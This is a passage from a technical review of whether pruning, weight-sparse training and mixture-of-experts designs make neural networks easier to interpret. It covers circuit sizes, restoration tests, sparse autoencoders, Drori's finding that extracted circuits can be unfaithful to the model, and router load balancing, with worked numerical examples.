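Counting weights instead of nodes makes the pruned circuits look far simpler, largely because pruning removed weights throughout the model. The circuits have about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But the average circuit contained a similar share of the model's weights before and after pruning, 22.8% in the original model and 24.2% in the finetuned model with 70% sparsity. That 24.2% of the surviving weights is 7.3% of the original number.

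Which count matters depends on what a researcher needs to explain. After pruning, a researcher who traces every connection has a third as many to follow, but one who has to work out what each node represents, which is the task Zhang has in mind, has slightly more to do.

The increase in nodes is small enough for choices in the method to affect it. When all the pictures of the class came first in the training data, the circuits of the distilled 90% pruned model were 6.1 points larger than the original's, compared with 1.5 points when the order was shuffled. When Zhang replaced ablated nodes with their activations on other pictures instead of averages, that model's circuits were not clearly larger. When the normalisation layers could amplify the remaining nodes, the pruned circuits looked slightly smaller, though the difference could have been chance. None of the variations produced a statistically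 clear decrease, including tests on a second model, DeiT-B. The evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them.

Zhang suggests that this is because neither Wanda nor magnitude pruning takes classes into account when scoring weights, so neither favours separate circuits. Both remove weights from a computation that the network learned while it was dense.

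### Putting a circuit's weights back

A circuit might reproduce a model's decisions without containing what the model depends on to make them. To test for this, Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights with Wanda, without finetuning, which lowered average accuracy on the 100 classes to 70%. Then, for one class at a time, Zhang restored deleted weights that connected nodes in that class's original circuit. On average, the restored weights made up only 3.6% of the weights in the model's blocks.

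Restoring weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured as the drop in the log-probability of the right class, summed over all classes. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators, the most damaged class, had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring their circuit brought it back to 92%.

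The weights in a circuit might be more important in general, so Zhang also restored weights from outside it that were in the same layers and had similar pruning scores. Restoring the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage, while restoring the same number of outside weights undid 8%. After magnitude pruning, the figures were 81% and 6%.

A repair also had to be specific to the class. Restoring weights chosen by their gradients in the pruned model made the model assign most pictures of other things to the class as well, while restoring the class's own circuit had almost no such effect.

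The restoration test is strong evidence that the circuits contain weights their classes depend on. But the circuits overlap, and restoring another class's circuit helped more than restoring random nodes. Zhang ran this test only on circuits from the original model, so it is less certain that circuits from pruned models are equally good.

The circuits also provide evidence on whether tangled tasks are harder to prune. Classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity. The rank correlation was 0.39 for Wanda and 0.42 for magnitude pruning, although an appendix gives 0.44 and 0.54. The link remained after Zhang accounted for six other factors, such as the model's initial accuracy and confidence on each class. But circuit size clearly improved predictions of accuracy loss for new classes only with magnitude pruning. A class that uses more of the network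 would plausibly lose more accuracy under pruning, whether or not it is entangled with other classes.

Both of Zhang's models are vision transformers trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, and language models might behave differently. The pruning removed individual weights rather than whole units. The confidence intervals reflect variation between classes, but not variation between repeated runs of the finetuning or the circuit search.

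### Reported gains from moderate pruning

Some researchers have found that moderate pruning improves interpretability. Their evidence comes mostly from attribution maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced a prediction.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, compared such maps with outlines of the objects in each picture. One score is the share of the map's total relevance that falls inside the outline. The other is the share of the map's most relevant pixels that lie on the object, counting only as many pixels as the object covers (the top 1,000 for an object of 1,000 pixels).

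Cassano and colleagues found "sweet spots", where accuracy and the map scores both improved, at 15% sparsity in ResNet18 and 25.8% in ResNet50. The transformer Swin had a partial sweet spot at 50% sparsity, where one of its scores got worse, and another transformer, ViT-B-32, had none. The researchers still conclude that pruning generally degrades interpretability.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, trained ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and pruned up to 70% of its weights. They made attribution maps with Vanilla Gradients, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up this sensitivity as a blank image gradually changes into the picture. With light pruning, both kinds of map concentrated relevance on fewer pixels.

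They also removed the pixels marked most relevant in each map and measured how quickly accuracy fell, because a good map identifies the pixels a network needs. By this test, Vanilla Gradients worked best at 20% pruning and Integrated Gradients at 50% to 70%.

But at those higher pruning levels, the network's concepts became harder to recognise. For the class "parachute", Suwal and colleagues extracted groups of image patches that the network represented similarly. In the unpruned network, the most important groups showed brightly coloured canopies against clear skies. From 30% pruning onwards, canopies were increasingly mixed with unrelated textures and water scenes, and by 70% most groups were mixed or irrelevant. Although this was a visual judgement about a single class, it means the study found evidence of both improvement and harm.

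Neither study describes a finetuned control like Zhang's. Cassano and colleagues put the network through a full training schedule after each round of pruning, so some of the improvement could come from longer training. (Their printed procedure saves each pruned network before retraining it. If that is the order they used, the first pruned network had no extra training, but all the later ones did.)

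Suwal and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their starting values in each round, so extra training is less of a concern. But they do not report repeated runs, and accuracy ranged from 83.1% to 85.6% across the pruning levels without a steady trend, so variation between runs might also explain small changes in the maps.

Tests that remove pixels have another problem, which Zhang exposed by also removing pixels in random order. The scores below summarise how confident the model stays as pixels are removed, so a lower score is supposed to mean a better map.

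| Model | Pixels removed in the map's order | Pixels removed in random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
| Finetuned without pruning | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 |
| 70% pruned, then finetuned | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| 90% pruned, then finetuned | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

The pruned models' confidence fell whichever pixels were removed, so the maps' better scores on the usual measure don't show that pruning improved them. At 90% sparsity, the maps' ordering of pixels scored hardly better than a random one. The pruned models were also more fragile internally. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, while the 70% pruned model kept 50% and the 90% pruned model kept 2%. Suwal and colleagues report no comparison with a random order, so fragility might account for some of the improvement they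 found.

The finetuned control also changes the interpretation of Zhang's single-neuron results. For each class, Zhang took the 50 most important neurons in the last block and measured how well each one distinguished that class from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 in the finetuned control, and 0.791 after 70% pruning and finetuning, so finetuning caused the loss and pruning partly offset it. In DeiT-B, pruning instead made neurons slightly less selective than finetuning alone did.

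Finetuning alone had at least as large an effect as 70% pruning in 10 of 14 comparisons across neurons, sparse autoencoder features and attribution maps. Without a finetuned but unpruned network as a control, a study of pruned networks could easily be measuring the effect of finetuning rather than pruning.

### Sparse autoencoders in pruned language models

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) looked for changes in the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models after pruning. They pruned three models with one or two billion weights, without finetuning them, and trained new autoencoders on each pruned version. They counted a feature of the dense model as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

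Rare features seemed to survive pruning much better than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and preserves specialised ones. That would be surprising if rare features overlap most in a small network, as theory suggests.

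The autoencoders themselves may have produced this pattern. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random seeds, fewer than 4% of their features matched, but between dense and lightly pruned models, 50% to 80% matched. They take the difference as confirmation that they were measuring real effects of pruning. But they used a single seed as the reference for these comparisons. If the autoencoders for the dense and pruned models both started from that seed, many features could match because they had started in the same place. Rare features receive less training and would stay closer to their starting points, which could make them look more robust. Comparing dense and pruned models using autoencoders with different seeds would help settle this.

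Their results also show why a better-fitting autoencoder doesn't necessarily mean a simpler model. As Wanda removed up to 60% of Gemma 3's weights, the share of variation that a new autoencoder failed to reproduce fell from 37% to 24%. The researchers suggest that pruning simplified the activations. But perplexity rose from 64 to about 111,000, so the model could no longer usefully predict text. Wanda damaged Llama 3.2 much less at 50% sparsity, raising perplexity from 18 to 53, and the autoencoder fitted slightly worse than before.

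Borobia and colleagues then removed features one at a time to test whether those that survive pruning matter more to a model's output. They found almost no difference. In the dense Gemma 3, the average change in the output was 0.695 for features that survived well and 0.696 for those that survived poorly. As described, however, the test passes the activations through the autoencoder before removing a feature. The autoencoder's errors, which are the same whichever feature is removed, could account for most of both numbers.

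Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, studied a more practical problem, whether an autoencoder trained on a dense model still works after pruning. Their analysis links the damage to the average squared change that pruning makes in a layer's outputs:

ε² = E‖ΔW x‖²

where ΔW is the change in the weights and x is the layer's input. For neuron A in the small layer at the start, with the input (10, 1), ε² is 5² = 25 after magnitude pruning and 2² = 4 after pruning with Wanda.

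As the theory predicts, removing half of Gemma 2 2B's weights by magnitude harmed existing autoencoders much more than pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT did. The theory also implies that SparseGPT should do best, because it estimates ε² most closely, but Wanda did as well or better on most measures.

Much of the harm did not show up in overall reconstruction scores. In the middle layers, a score for how well the model's predictions are preserved when the autoencoder's copy replaces the real activations fell only from 0.989 to 0.964 after magnitude pruning. But researchers also use autoencoders to switch off one concept while leaving others alone, and the score for this fell from 0.042 to 0.009 after magnitude pruning and to 0.030 after pruning with Wanda. These findings matter to anyone who wants to reuse an autoencoder on a pruned model, but they don't show whether pruning made the model simpler,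 because an old autoencoder can fail on a simpler model or keep working on one that is no simpler.

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) claim in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that extreme sparsity causes an "interpretability collapse". They tested this by training an image model together with a sparse autoencoder on pictures of simple shapes, not by pruning the weights of a trained network. During training, they gradually reduced the number of autoencoder features that could be active at once from 500 to 50, out of 8,192. By the end, 34% of the features were almost never active on one set of pictures, dSprites, and 63% on another.

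A model that can use only 50 features at a time may need a smaller dictionary, so an unused feature is not necessarily a lost concept. The quality of the reconstructed pictures did not fall sharply, and neither did a standard measure of how well the model separated the factors behind the pictures. Roy and colleagues also give inconsistent counts of specialised features. For dSprites, one table gives 1,188 after the reduction, while another gives 1,188 before it and 328 after. The experiment tested autoencoders trained with few active features, so it can't settle what happens when an engineer prunes a network's weights.

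### Why the measures disagree

The measures can disagree even with good controls, because they describe different things. For each of the 100 classes, Zhang compared the change in circuit size after pruning with the changes in the neuron, autoencoder and attribution scores. No correlation was stronger than 0.15 in either direction, and none was clearly different from zero, so there was no clear sign that classes whose neurons became more selective also ended up with smaller circuits.

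Scoring a map by how well it matches an object's outline confuses the quality of the map with the behaviour of the network. Cassano and colleagues show a picture of a fish that ResNet50 labels as a sturgeon before pruning, and as a chameleon and then a Komodo dragon as pruning continues. Over the same stages, the maps increasingly highlight scales and the pattern of a net. If the network did rely on the net, an accurate map would highlight it and score badly for marking an area outside the fish.

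A network can also be simple in how it responds to its inputs, whatever its internal parts look like. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a network's decision into interactions, the effects of particular combinations of inputs. Suppose a network's score for "bird" is 0 when the whole picture is hidden, 1 when only the eye or only the beak is visible, and 5 when both are. The eye and the beak contribute 1 each, and their interaction contributes the other 3.

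Li and colleagues pruned two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, without finetuning them. Accuracy hardly changed at first. Interactions involving up to three image patches kept about 82% of their total strength, while more complex ones kept only about 30%. The interactions that disappeared had almost cancelled each other out, with about half raising the score for the right class and half lowering it. Accuracy collapsed only when further pruning removed the simple interactions as well.

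This resembles the hopeful possibility that Frankle and Bau described, in which surplus weights obscure a simpler function. However, pruning creates new interactions, which these percentages exclude, so the pruned networks may not have had fewer complex interactions in total. The interactions that disappeared had contributed very little to the decision, so a researcher could have ignored them in the original network. A network with simpler interactions does not necessarily have smaller circuits either, because it could use one neuron or a thousand to combine an eye and a beak.

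## Training networks with sparse weights from the start

Pruning a finished network leaves its circuits about as large as before, perhaps because the network learned its computations while its weights were dense. A network that has few connections while it learns might develop simpler circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training language models in which nearly all weights are zero. The circuits they extracted were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predict text equally well. But the sparse models needed far more computing power, and a replication found that such circuits can misrepresent how a model works.

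### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2. Most have eight layers, connected by a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. They were trained on Python code written by GPT-4 models. After each update, a step added to the usual training procedure sets all but the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix to zero, leaving every matrix with the same fraction of nonzero weights. The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens.

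Suppose a matrix may keep two weights, and an update produces 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The method keeps 0.9 and −0.5, the two largest in magnitude, and sets the others to zero. It still computes gradients for the two zeros, so a deleted weight can return. If −0.5 later shrinks to −0.1 and an update moves one of the zeros to 0.15, the method keeps the 0.15 and deletes the −0.1. The network can reorganise its connections in this way as it learns. Pruning a finished model and holding the deleted weights at zero does not allow this.

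Gao and colleagues found that training works much better if the network starts dense. They steadily lowered the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also limited activations, but only mildly. In most places in the network, a quarter of the values could be nonzero. Korznikov and colleagues did the opposite in their Sparse Transformer, keeping the weights dense and strictly limiting how many neurons could be active.

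One component, a 2,048 × 2,048 table of numbers, stays dense. It helps predict the next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

### Twenty small tasks

To compare circuits, the researchers wrote 20 Python tasks in which a model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it closes a list with one bracket or two. A harder task tests whether the model remembers that a variable is a set rather than a string.

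For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right token, so a loss of 0.15 means p is about 86%. A node in the circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads from one dimension and writes to another therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

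The search gives each node a number between −1 and 1 and keeps the node if that number is positive. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce

loss on the task + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. As in Csordás and colleagues' search for the weights a task needs, a smooth approximation supplies the gradients. The search mean-ablates deleted nodes, using their averages over the training text. Gao and colleagues then look for the number of nodes that just meets the target loss. They also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores, a correction that they are not sure is justified in general.

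The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, and they remained smaller across a range of target losses. When the researchers removed only the circuit from the sparse model, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that the circuit was necessary for the task. It was also sufficient, as judged by mean ablation.

They measure size by counting edges, which favors sparse models. Ten neurons reading from the same ten dimensions have 100 incoming edges in a dense model but might have only 20 in a sparse one. Some of the 16-fold reduction could therefore come from fewer connections per node rather than fewer nodes. Similarly, the circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformers had far fewer weights but slightly more nodes.

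Making weights sparser in a model of fixed size shrank the circuits but worsened the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues got both smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. The wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible places to put them. Training on more text also improved predictions, but it generally enlarged the circuits.

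### How one model closes a string

The simplest circuit the researchers describe has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, as in print("hello"). The tokenizer treats the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies values mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. The circuit uses one such head and two neurons:

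1. In the earliest MLP, one neuron produces a positive output for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, the attention head uses the output of the detector neuron as its key. It therefore finds the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the output of the other neuron to the current position. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

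OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that deleting these few connections makes the model fail at the task.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, 32 of which are not part of this circuit. Gao and colleagues take the low total as a sign that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also checked what the nodes respond to across all the training text, and only some had a single meaning everywhere.

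The circuit for closing nested lists is less tidy, but it gives better evidence about the whole model. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one.

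Gao and colleagues found this failure in the unpruned model when they made lists longer. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. The explanation had therefore correctly predicted mistakes on new inputs, which is a much harder test than reproducing correct answers. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

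This circuit's six main channels have 283 edges. The simplified description leaves out another 59 channels and neurons, which have 1,217 more edges. The researchers removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, and they warn that doing this can hide superposition. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

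### Why this is not ordinary compression

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model from the start instead of shrinking an existing one. Only one in 1,000 of its weights is nonzero, but the model is much larger than a dense one of the same ability, so it is not compressed. The paper's lay summary for the ICML 2026 conference describes the aim as many more neurons with far fewer connections each.

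The sizes of some later models illustrate the difference. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The last column below is the product of the other figures.

| Width of the stream | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights | All weights, including zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
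| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million | 32 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million | 260 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million | 450 million |

The model with a width of 3,072 has almost as many nonzero weights as the dense model, and a computer must also store their positions, so it saves little or no storage. Its matrices have nearly 200 times as many entries as the dense model's. The four models are not matched for ability, so the table shows only where the method places its nonzero weights.

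The extra positions add a lot of computing time because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, an H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits designed for this and about 60 trillion in its other circuits. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply many zeros or use the slower circuits. The slower circuits save time only when fewer than 1% of weights are nonzero. Training is even harder to speed up because the method also requires gradients for the zero weights.

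The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect scattered weights ever to be as efficient as dense ones. A short post by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits. Most features in a sparse model cannot influence each other because no weight connects them, whereas a researcher studying a dense model must also work out which of the many small connections are side effects of superposition.

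Size is the other obstacle. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Some follow-up work has used small models and milder sparsity. For example, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) sets 75% of the weights to zero to get circuits small enough to extract and compare repeatedly.

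Extracting a circuit from a sparse model resembles task-specific compression. The string-closing circuit is useful as an explanation, but it only chooses between two tokens in one kind of context, so it is not useful as a smaller, deployable model.

### Bridges to existing dense models

Since frontier models are dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside small modules called bridges, one before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

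Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse activations at point i, fᵢ the encoder and gᵢ the decoder. One part of the training loss penalises poor translations:

Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

NMSE is the average squared error, scaled so that large activations do not dominate. A good translation alone would not ensure that the two models compute in the same way. Training therefore also runs hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. It penalises hybrids whose predictions differ from the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide the blocks between the two models. Training uses only hybrids that switch models once.

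They then tested whether a feature found in the sparse model corresponds to something in the dense one. In the string-closing task, they found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They calculated how its activation would change if a double mark became a single one, passed that change through the bridge and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon also had the expected effect, but it was weaker.

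These tests show that the dense model uses information about quotation marks at the point where the researchers intervened, but not that it obtains or uses that information by the same steps as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary. They suggest bridging a dense model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, which would take less work than explaining everything the model does.

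Two other methods also start from a dense model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further to make its attention sparse while keeping its pretraining loss the same. The computation for a task then concentrates in a few heads and connections. Ordinary pruning did not simplify circuits like this, so further training that rewards sparsity may matter more than deleting weights. But the paper mainly covers attention, and warns against treating its circuits as complete explanations. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead breaks a dense model's weights into sparse factors.

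### Circuits that differ from the model

Drori's replication only partly confirmed the main result. It used three tasks: matching a pronoun to a name, choosing a pronoun when a sentence contains two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but on the punctuation task only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the advantage on the pronoun tasks is not just a result of having fewer connections per node.

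The circuits also looked interpretable. But choosing what to delete is a form of training, so it might assemble a circuit that the original model never used. Earlier researchers had found that a well-chosen mask can make even a network with random weights perform well on image tasks.

To test this, Drori invented a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the pruned model had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate. This was only somewhat larger than the circuit for the real pronoun task, which needed about ten nodes to reach a similar loss.

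The model presumably distinguishes male from female names already, so the search only had to find some accidental connection between that distinction and the two words. It could choose from more than 10⁸⁷ possible sets of 30 nodes out of 10,000.

Circuits for the real tasks had problems too. In the original model, one attention head attended from the last word to the name. In the circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words because the search had deleted its queries and keys. The circuit still worked, since the head kept its values, which were large only for names. Studying this circuit would therefore not show how the model finds the name.

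Some nodes had a different meaning in the circuit than in the original model, because a node's activation depends on its inputs and the search had removed many of them. One node was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another signalled questions in the circuit, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

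Drori also checked whether circuits handle new inputs the way the model does. In the task with two names, the right pronoun refers to the first person, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every example used in the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. If both people are women, the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

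The original model was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on pairs of the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the pronoun to the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits behaved like the model on the examples used to find them but did nearly the opposite on others, giving almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender.

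### Normalisation and other shortcuts

LayerNorm, which rescales activations according to their overall size, may be part of the explanation. Suppose the activations entering the final LayerNorm have a component of 5 in the direction that favours the right answer and 50 in other directions. Their length is √(5² + 50²), or about 50.2, and dividing by it leaves 0.10 in the first direction. If a circuit keeps a component of only 1 in each, the length is 1.41 and the result is 0.71. The circuit therefore favours the right answer about seven times as strongly, even though it keeps only a fifth of the original signal in that direction.

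Drori removed this advantage by making the circuit use the original model's scaling. In the example, the signal would then be 1/50.2, or about 0.02, and the circuit would need more nodes. Circuits did become much larger in the experiment. On pairs of the same gender, the change made them behave more like the original model at a width of 3,072, but less like it at a width of 1,024. Drori suggests that lucky or unlucky search settings might explain the difference, but on this evidence LayerNorm is not the only problem.

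The choice of ablation also matters. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. A commenter on the post reported that their team had generally found the opposite. Drori later suspected that using averages would have produced more faithful circuits, but the circuits found that way needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used averages, so their circuits may be less affected, but this has not been tested.

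"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" acknowledges that its circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. That standard requires that any supposedly irrelevant activation can be replaced with its value on other text, not only with its average, without harming performance. Activations with the same supposed meaning should also be interchangeable. If deleting a circuit damages performance, its nodes matter to the model, but a node whose role changes could also pass that test. The evidence for the bracket-counting circuit is stronger because researchers used it to predict errors in the unpruned model.

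Another reply to Drori proposed deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. Suppose three nodes change the score of the right answer by +1, +3 and −3. A circuit that contains only the +1 node looks complete, because deleting the other two together leaves the score unchanged. If an adversary deletes only the +3 node, the score falls from 1 to −2, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. The adversary must delete the same nodes for every example in a batch, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual examples.

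Drori's results show problems with the method of extracting circuits, but Drori says they reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. They also leave the 16-fold figure uncertain, because some of the difference could come from the search if it finds shortcuts more easily in sparse models than in dense ones. Drori recommends repeating the comparison with a more faithful method.

### Explaining one weight at a time

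Another test does not involve extracting circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule can predict when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text in the model's training data.

They set one MLP weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure

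recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

where L₀ is the original model's loss, L_off the loss without the weight and L_rule the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies. They also restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, and call the same quantity the inverse. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.0095, an inverse of 0.05. The score is 0.9, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions does not count, because it could recover most of the effect without explaining anything.

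The researchers tested the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70M, which is also dense. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rules | On one new sample | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
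| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Stricter testing widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier version of the study, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the single new sample. The later abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

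The models ranked in the same order when three other language models wrote the rules, but the percentages shifted by up to about 30 points. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because most single weights in the dense models hardly affect the loss. Random variation can therefore obscure their scores. Roughly a quarter of the large-effect weights in the sparse models passed the strict test, but the dense models had very few such weights to examine. The gap may partly reflect how much each weight affects the loss, as well as how easy its effect is to describe. Width could also contribute, if the dense control is the narrow model in Drori's table.

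About 85–90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable short rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as trivially interpretable, and so say that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations. That figure is less informative, because any heavily pruned network would be mostly interpretable if its zero weights counted.

Some of those weights may have a clear purpose that the rules can't express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The method still can't describe broader ideas, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. The rules also predict only when a weight matters and don't explain what it contributes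 to the computation.

A neuron's weights can still reveal detail that its label leaves out. One neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Among its 20 most influential incoming weights, some raise its activation for those verbs, others lower it for verbs of thought such as "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops. A researcher who looked only at the neuron's output would see the sum of these effects and could easily mistake it for a single function.

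## Mixture-of-experts models and the removal of experts

Weight-sparse transformers are still small research models, but many of the largest language models already have separate groups of neurons built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces the usual single large MLP with many small ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi-K2, one of the models in *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025), has 384 experts per layer and about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. If each expert served one task, an engineer could delete whole experts and a researcher could study them one at a time, but ordinary training only partly divides tasks among experts in this way.

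### How a router picks experts

A small matrix called the router, W_r, gives each expert a score for the current token x. The scores are s = W_r x, and a softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their weighted outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), over the top k experts

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the experts' scores for one token are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer runs experts 1 and 2. Many models then rescale the two weights to add up to 1, which makes them 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (4, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the layer outputs (2.92, 0.54). Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

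Experts 3 and 4 require no computation here, but they still take up memory. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* that DeepSeek-R1, with 256 experts per layer, takes up about 1,500 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Removing experts mainly saves memory, since each token still uses as many experts as before.

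### Why balancing the load can work against specialisation

Without intervention, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then get most of the training. Developers usually discourage this with a load-balancing loss:

N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the expert's average weight.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses one per token. Experts 1 and 2 split the code evenly, experts 3 and 4 split the French evenly, and each expert's average router weight equals its share of tokens. On a batch that is half code and half French, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, and the load-balancing loss is 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1, the value for perfect balance. On a batch of only code, experts 1 and 2 each get half the tokens, and the loss is 4 × 2 × 0.5² = 2. Training then pushes the router to send some code to the French experts.

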